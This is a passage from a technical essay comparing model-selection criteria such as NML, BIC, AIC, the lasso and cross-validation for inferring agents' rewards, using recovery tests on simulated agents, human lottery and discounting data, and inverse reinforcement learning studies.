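The lasso, a popular method in statistics, uses no labels. It fits all the rewards at once with a luckiness function that falls off exponentially with the sum of their absolute values, which sets weak rewards to exactly zero. The rate of the fall-off, λ, replaces the label code. With λ = 11.5 in natural-log units, a fruit needs 62 acceptances to get a nonzero reward, the same as with equal labels. But the lasso also shrinks the rewards it keeps. A fruit that the agent takes 70 times gets a reward of 0.34, although the best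 fit is 0.85.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Classes other than the 16 subsets are also reasonable for this experiment. Suppose the agent takes each fruit 58 times. No single fruit's record justifies a parameter, and both label codes select zero for all four. But an analyst might also have included a class in which all fruits share one reward. That class pools 232 acceptances out of 400. Its best fit saves 7.42 bits, and its complexity is 4.69 bits. If its label is as long as the one for indifference, it beats indifference by 2.73 bits, and we infer that the agent mildly likes fruit.

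Grünwald gives a similar example with Markov chains, where either of two one-parameter classes can be the next smaller class below a larger one. He concedes that different ways of dividing the hypotheses into classes may be equally justified and lead to different inferences from small samples. He thinks every method that selects models and parameters together has this problem, and that it can be avoided only by treating all hypotheses alike, which leads to extreme overfitting.

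His hybrid code suggests a working rule, since the sender states explicitly only what the analyst wants to select. Rewards belong in separate classes if the difference between them matters to the user, and can otherwise share a class. A shopkeeper deciding which fruits to stock needs the subsets, while a researcher asking whether the animal likes fruit at all needs the class with one shared reward. Neither needs separate classes for θ = 0.5 and θ = 1. Rewards that predict the same behaviour in every setting of interest should never be in separate classes.

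The list has to be fixed before anyone looks at the choices, because a boundary drawn around the observed frequency leaves out bits that the label should have included. If an analyst thinks of the shared-reward class only after seeing four counts of 58, they should use new choices to decide whether it belongs on the list. Analysts should also check label codes the same way they check grids. For the record with 63 apples, the analyst should report both an apple reward of 0.53 and indifference to all four fruits, each with the label code that selects it.

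## Testing a criterion on simulated agents and recorded choices

For the record with 63 apples, two reasonable label codes lead to different rewards, and nobody can check which reward is right because the agent's true reward is unknown. With a simulated agent, the analyst sets the reward, lets the agent choose, and sees whether each criterion recovers that reward.

A recovery test starts with the reward classes to be compared. The analyst draws a reward from one class, uses it to simulate a record of the same kind and length as the real one, and applies every criterion to the simulated record. After many repetitions for each class, the analyst counts how often each criterion selects the class that produced the record. The resulting percentages are accurate to about one percentage point with 10,000 simulated records, but can be off by as much as 14 points with 50.

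### One hundred choices and one thousand

The fruit example needs no simulation. Only the number of apples chosen matters, so we can add up the exact probabilities. In the next table, an indifferent agent counts as misjudged if the code attributes to it a preference for either fruit. The apple-lovers take the apple 64% of the time in the rows for 100 choices and 55% in the rows for 1,000.

| Choices | Code for the preference | Fewest apples that show a preference | Indifferent agents misjudged | Apple-lovers recognised |
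|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Uniform mixture | 61 | 3.5% | 77% |
| 100 | NML | 62 | 2.1% | 70% |
| 100 | All 101 frequencies | 66 | 0.2% | 38% |
| 1,000 | Uniform mixture | 541 | 1.0% | 73% |
| 1,000 | NML | 543 | 0.7% | 68% |
| 1,000 | All 1,001 frequencies | 559 | 0.02% | 29% |

A shorter code doesn't mean fewer errors. Indifference takes one bit per choice whichever code we use for the preference, so shortening the preference code lowers the number of apples an agent must choose before we attribute a preference to it. We then recognise more real preferences, but also attribute preferences to more indifferent agents. The code with all frequencies is longer than the NML code on every record, yet it misjudges the fewest indifferent agents.

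The best code therefore depends on how common indifference is and how much each kind of error matters. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents are indifferent and the other 100 take the apple 64% of the time. With 100 choices from each agent, the uniform mixture attributes a preference to about 109 agents, about 32 of them wrongly. NML attributes a preference to 89 agents, about 19 of them wrongly, and the code with all frequencies attributes one to 40, about two of them wrongly.

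With 1,000 choices, all three codes detect the 64% agent's preference almost every time, so which code is used matters only for weaker preferences. The thresholds move closer together, from 61%, 62% and 66% apples to 54.1%, 54.3% and 55.9%. A conventional significance test at the 5% level has the same threshold as the uniform mixture with 100 choices, but with 1,000 its threshold is only 53.2%, and it still misclassifies 4.6% of indifferent agents.

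A criterion can also detect a preference but get its direction wrong. If an agent takes the apple over the pear 52% of the time, NML detects a preference in about 3% of its 100-choice records, and in about one in nine of those, the detected preference is for pears.

Someone who attributes a reward to an agent is making a claim about that agent, so they need to know how often such claims are wrong. Recovery is therefore a relevant test even though, as Myung and colleagues explain, the derivation of NML never assumes that a true distribution exists. But the simulated agents follow the analyst's own choice rule, so the error rates may not hold for real agents that follow a different one.

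### The case for the enumerative code

Boullé and colleagues run the same kind of test on coin tosses and recommend the enumerative code over NML, mainly because it's shorter for nearly all sequences. The enumerative code has the same length as the uniform mixture. With ten tosses, NML is shorter for only two of the 1,024 possible sequences, all heads and all tails. For long sequences, the enumerative code is shorter whenever the frequency of heads is between 11.4% and 88.6%.

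However, this argument counts every sequence equally, as if a fair coin or an indifferent agent had produced them. Most sequences are close to half heads and half tails, and for these, indifference gives a shorter code than either of the two codes. Most of the enumerative code's advantage is therefore on records where it can't change the inference.

Their results on detecting bias are more relevant. For a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, they calculate how many tosses each code needs for a 50% chance of detecting the bias. Because the thresholds are whole numbers, this chance rises and falls slightly as tosses are added, so they give ranges of 96 to 115 tosses for the enumerative code and 126 to 145 for NML. They describe the difference as about 10%, but by these figures NML needs 26% to 31% more tosses. The enumerative code detects the bias sooner, but when the record is long it also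 wrongly finds a bias in fair coins about 60% more often.

Boullé and colleagues also mix fair and biased coins in equal numbers. The enumerative code classifies more coins correctly than NML when the bias is slight. When the bias is strong, both codes detect it, and NML does slightly better because it misclassifies fewer fair coins.

The difference grows with the number of options. In long sequences of equally likely outcomes, the enumerative code wrongly finds a bias about 2.5 times as often as NML when there are three outcomes, and more than five times as often when there are five. But it needs about 40% fewer throws than NML to detect a five-sided die that lands on one side 30% of the time. The choice between these codes should therefore matter more for agents with many possible actions than for an agent choosing between two fruits.

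Boullé and colleagues also show that the enumerative code is an NML code, but for a different class. Each member of that class produces a fixed number of heads and makes all sequences with that number equally likely. Each code therefore has the smallest worst-case regret for its own class. The usual class seems more natural for attributing rewards, since an agent with a steady preference for apples doesn't aim to take exactly 64 of them.

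### Theories of risk and time

In the fruit example, the alternative to a preference was a class with no parameters. Economists more often compare classes that have the same number of parameters but differ in flexibility, as the Stevens and Fechner models do. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, tests NML on such theories, calculating complexity in nats from the large-sample formula.

In one test, a simulated person states a certainty equivalent for each of 50 lotteries, which is the sure amount they consider as good as the lottery. Under expected utility, the person weighs outcomes by their true probabilities, and the reward for money has two parameters, one for its curvature and one for existing wealth. Under dual theory, the reward is the amount of money, but the person distorts the probabilities, and two parameters describe the distortion. An analyst compares the two theories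 to decide whether the reward or the planner explains attitudes to risk.

Cueva simulated 10,000 data sets under each theory. When dual theory was true, all the criteria recovered it about 99% of the time. When expected utility was true, NML recovered it in 99% of cases, but BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a fixed penalty per parameter, each recovered it in only 48%. Cross-validation, which fits a theory to part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest, recovered it in 68%. The two parameters of expected utility have similar effects on the certainty equivalents, so its complexity is 1.88 nats, compared with 5.12 for dual theory. BIC and AIC do not account for this difference, so they often select dual theory.

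The complexity depends on the lotteries as well as the theory. Cueva repeated the test with one parameter per theory and three sets of 50 lotteries.

| Lotteries | True theory | Complexity in nats | NML correct | BIC correct | Cross-validation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Expected utility | 2.50 | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Varied | Dual theory | 2.18 | >99% | 98% | 97% |
| Similar payoffs | Expected utility | 0.19 | 99% | 88% | 56% |
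| Similar payoffs | Dual theory | 2.18 | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Similar probabilities | Expected utility | 1.97 | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Similar probabilities | Dual theory | 0.04 | >99% | 88% | 49% |

With varied lotteries, the theories are close in complexity and NML has no clear advantage. When the payoffs are all similar, the curvature of the reward hardly affects the answers, so expected utility becomes a very simple theory. BIC doesn't take this into account. Cross-validation does even worse, because the curvature is hard to estimate, which makes predictions unreliable. An experimenter can calculate the complexities before collecting data and choose lotteries that don't favour one theory.

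The two smallest complexities are probably too low. If the parameter range contains only about one distinguishable value, best fits will often lie at the edge of the range, where the large-sample formula is unreliable. If the certainty equivalents change in proportion to the parameter, the exact complexities are about 0.79 and 0.71 nats instead of 0.19 and 0.04. The difference between the theories is then smaller but in the same direction.

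Cueva also compares two theories of how people discount delayed money. Under hyperbolic discounting, people become less impatient as the delay grows, while under constant-sensitivity discounting they may become less or more impatient. For simulated people with hyperbolic discounting, NML selected the right theory more than 99% of the time and BIC 62% of the time. For those with constant-sensitivity discounting, NML was right 90% of the time and BIC more than 99%, but Cueva simulated only people who become more impatient. Someone with constant-sensitivity discounting who becomes less impatient makes choices that look almost hyperbolic, so NML would usually wrongly choose the simpler hyperbolic theory.

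### Three sets of human choices

Recorded choices show how much the criterion matters in practice, but they can't show which criterion is right. Cueva reanalyses data from three experiments, and in two of them changing the criterion changes which theory is selected.

In a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Miettinen and colleagues (2020), 96 people each stated whether they would cooperate when moving first, and how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. These choices give eight possible strategies, so listing everyone's strategy takes 288 bits, or three bits each. Cueva compares five reward functions for coding the same data, using a softmax rule. The shortest code, at about 257 bits, comes from a reward that combines a person's own payoff with the payoff they would get if the other player used the same strategy. A purely self-interested reward gives a code of about 304 bits, which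 is longer than the list.

An older measure of predictive success by the economist Reinhard Selten selects the same reward. It subtracts the share of strategies that a theory allows, here 37.5%, from the share of people whose strategy fits the theory without error, 55%. The positive result suggests that the theory works even without a softmax rule. But when Cueva turns this error-free version into a code with a fixed penalty for misfits, the code takes about 307 bits, again more than the list.

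The criteria select different theories when applied to lottery data. Bruhin and colleagues (2010) collected certainty equivalents for 50 lotteries from each of 179 people, and Cueva selects a theory for each person separately. The table shows how many people each criterion assigns to each of the three most common theories.

| Theory | NML | BIC | AIC | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted probabilities, one parameter | 86 | 49 | 29 | 26 |
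| Distorted probabilities, two parameters | 56 | 70 | 53 | 43 |
| Distorted probabilities and curved rewards, four parameters | 15 | 44 | 76 | 78 |
| Seven other theories | 22 | 16 | 21 | 32 |

By AIC or cross-validation, the typical person has a curved reward for money. By NML, the typical person values money linearly and distorts probabilities.

NML's penalty on complex theories here depends on the minimum noise level, which the analyst has to choose. Each theory has a parameter for the amount of noise in the answers, and its complexity would be infinite if the noise could be arbitrarily small. Cueva sets the minimum at about 1.4% of the gap between a lottery's two payoffs, because people chose from a scale of 20 sure amounts and their answers can't be measured more precisely than that. This reason is sensible, but according to the large-sample formula, halving the minimum would add about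 one bit for each parameter other than the noise, the same as halving the spacing of a crude grid. The four-parameter theory would then fall another three bits behind the one-parameter theory for every person.

Cueva compares theories of discounting for delayed money using pooled data from 67 people at six delays, collected by Abdellaoui and colleagues (2010). AIC, BIC and cross-validation select constant-sensitivity discounting, but NML selects hyperbolic discounting. The constant-sensitivity theory fits better by 0.30 nats but is more complex by 0.94 nats, so hyperbolic discounting is ahead under NML by 0.64 nats, or less than one bit. This small margin is weak evidence for either theory. The pooled analysis also treats differences between people as noise, and the 402 answers aren't independent because they come from only 67 people.

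### Reward complexity in sequential tasks

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have mostly used methods other than MDL to decide how complex a reward may be. The method in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to refined MDL, since it adds a penalty for the whole reward class to a measure of fit. If an agent's policy is optimal for a reward, no small change to the policy can increase the expected total reward, so the gradient of that total with respect to the policy is zero. The estimated size of this gradient therefore measures how badly a reward fits. The penalty is an upper bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs.

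Qu and colleagues tested this criterion on a simulated control task in which the true reward depends on the squares of the state and the action. They compared five nested classes of polynomial rewards using 1,000 trajectories. The sum of misfit and penalty, averaged over 50 trials, was lowest for the third class, the smallest that contains the true reward. The method rarely selected either of the two smaller classes.

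When the number of trajectories grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the Rademacher penalty shrinks by a factor of 10, while a code-length penalty of ½ log n bits per parameter, divided by the number of trajectories, shrinks by a factor of 60. The Rademacher penalty also depends on the units of the features. If the analyst measures a distance in centimetres instead of metres, that feature's contribution to the penalty becomes 100 times larger, whereas the NML complexity changes only if the class's predictions change.

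Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select individual features instead of classes. Their candidates are the state variables and all products of two of them. They estimate how probable each demonstrated trajectory is, then rank the features by how well each one alone predicts that probability. The ranking doesn't use code lengths and doesn't by itself determine how many features to keep.

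Baimukashev and colleagues judge the result by training a new policy on the recovered reward and scoring it with the true one. This is a fairer test than comparing reward parameters, because it doesn't count equivalent rewards with different parameters as errors. On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the selected features gave an average score of 455 out of 500, compared with 115 for all the candidate features and 93 for features chosen by hand. The full set includes the selected features, so a larger class can do worse even when it contains a good reward. They suggest noise or chance correlations as the reason. On the other two tasks, using all the features worked about as well as selecting some.

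*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) models an animal as switching at random between several reward functions. The analyst must choose how many, and for mice in a labyrinth with 127 locations, BIC selected two. Thirsty mice first headed for the water and later returned to the entrance, while mice with free access to water explored before returning.

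In another experiment, mice chose between two water spouts, and the spout that gave water changed from time to time. BIC supported either two or three rewards, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because the result was easier to interpret biologically. Their finding that mice sometimes explore deliberately after a change is based on the third reward, so it depends partly on a choice that BIC didn't settle.

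How one counts parameters could matter here. The state consists of the last three choices and their outcomes, which gives 64 states and 128 rewards for state-action pairs. Only 64 combinations of these rewards affect softmax choices. With 10,000 choices, counting all 128 makes the BIC penalty for each additional reward function about 425 bits too large. BIC is also unreliable here because, if the animal has only one goal, the data don't determine the parameters of a second, which makes the model singular.

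None of these three studies computes an NML code for a reward class, so the results for fruits, lotteries and delayed payments are only indirect evidence about sequential tasks. They suggest that design will matter in those tasks too. For instance, if both fruits arrive ten steps after the choice and the discount factor is 0.9, the complexity of the class with θ between −4 and 4 falls from 3.51 to about 2.6 bits, while BIC's penalty stays at 3.32 bits.

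A direct test could use the grid world with four balloons. With four possible goals and one error rate, finding the best fit for a record only requires counting how many of its moves are best for each goal. An analyst could therefore estimate the NML sum from sampled trajectories and measure how often NML, BIC and a mixture code recover a simulated agent's goal.
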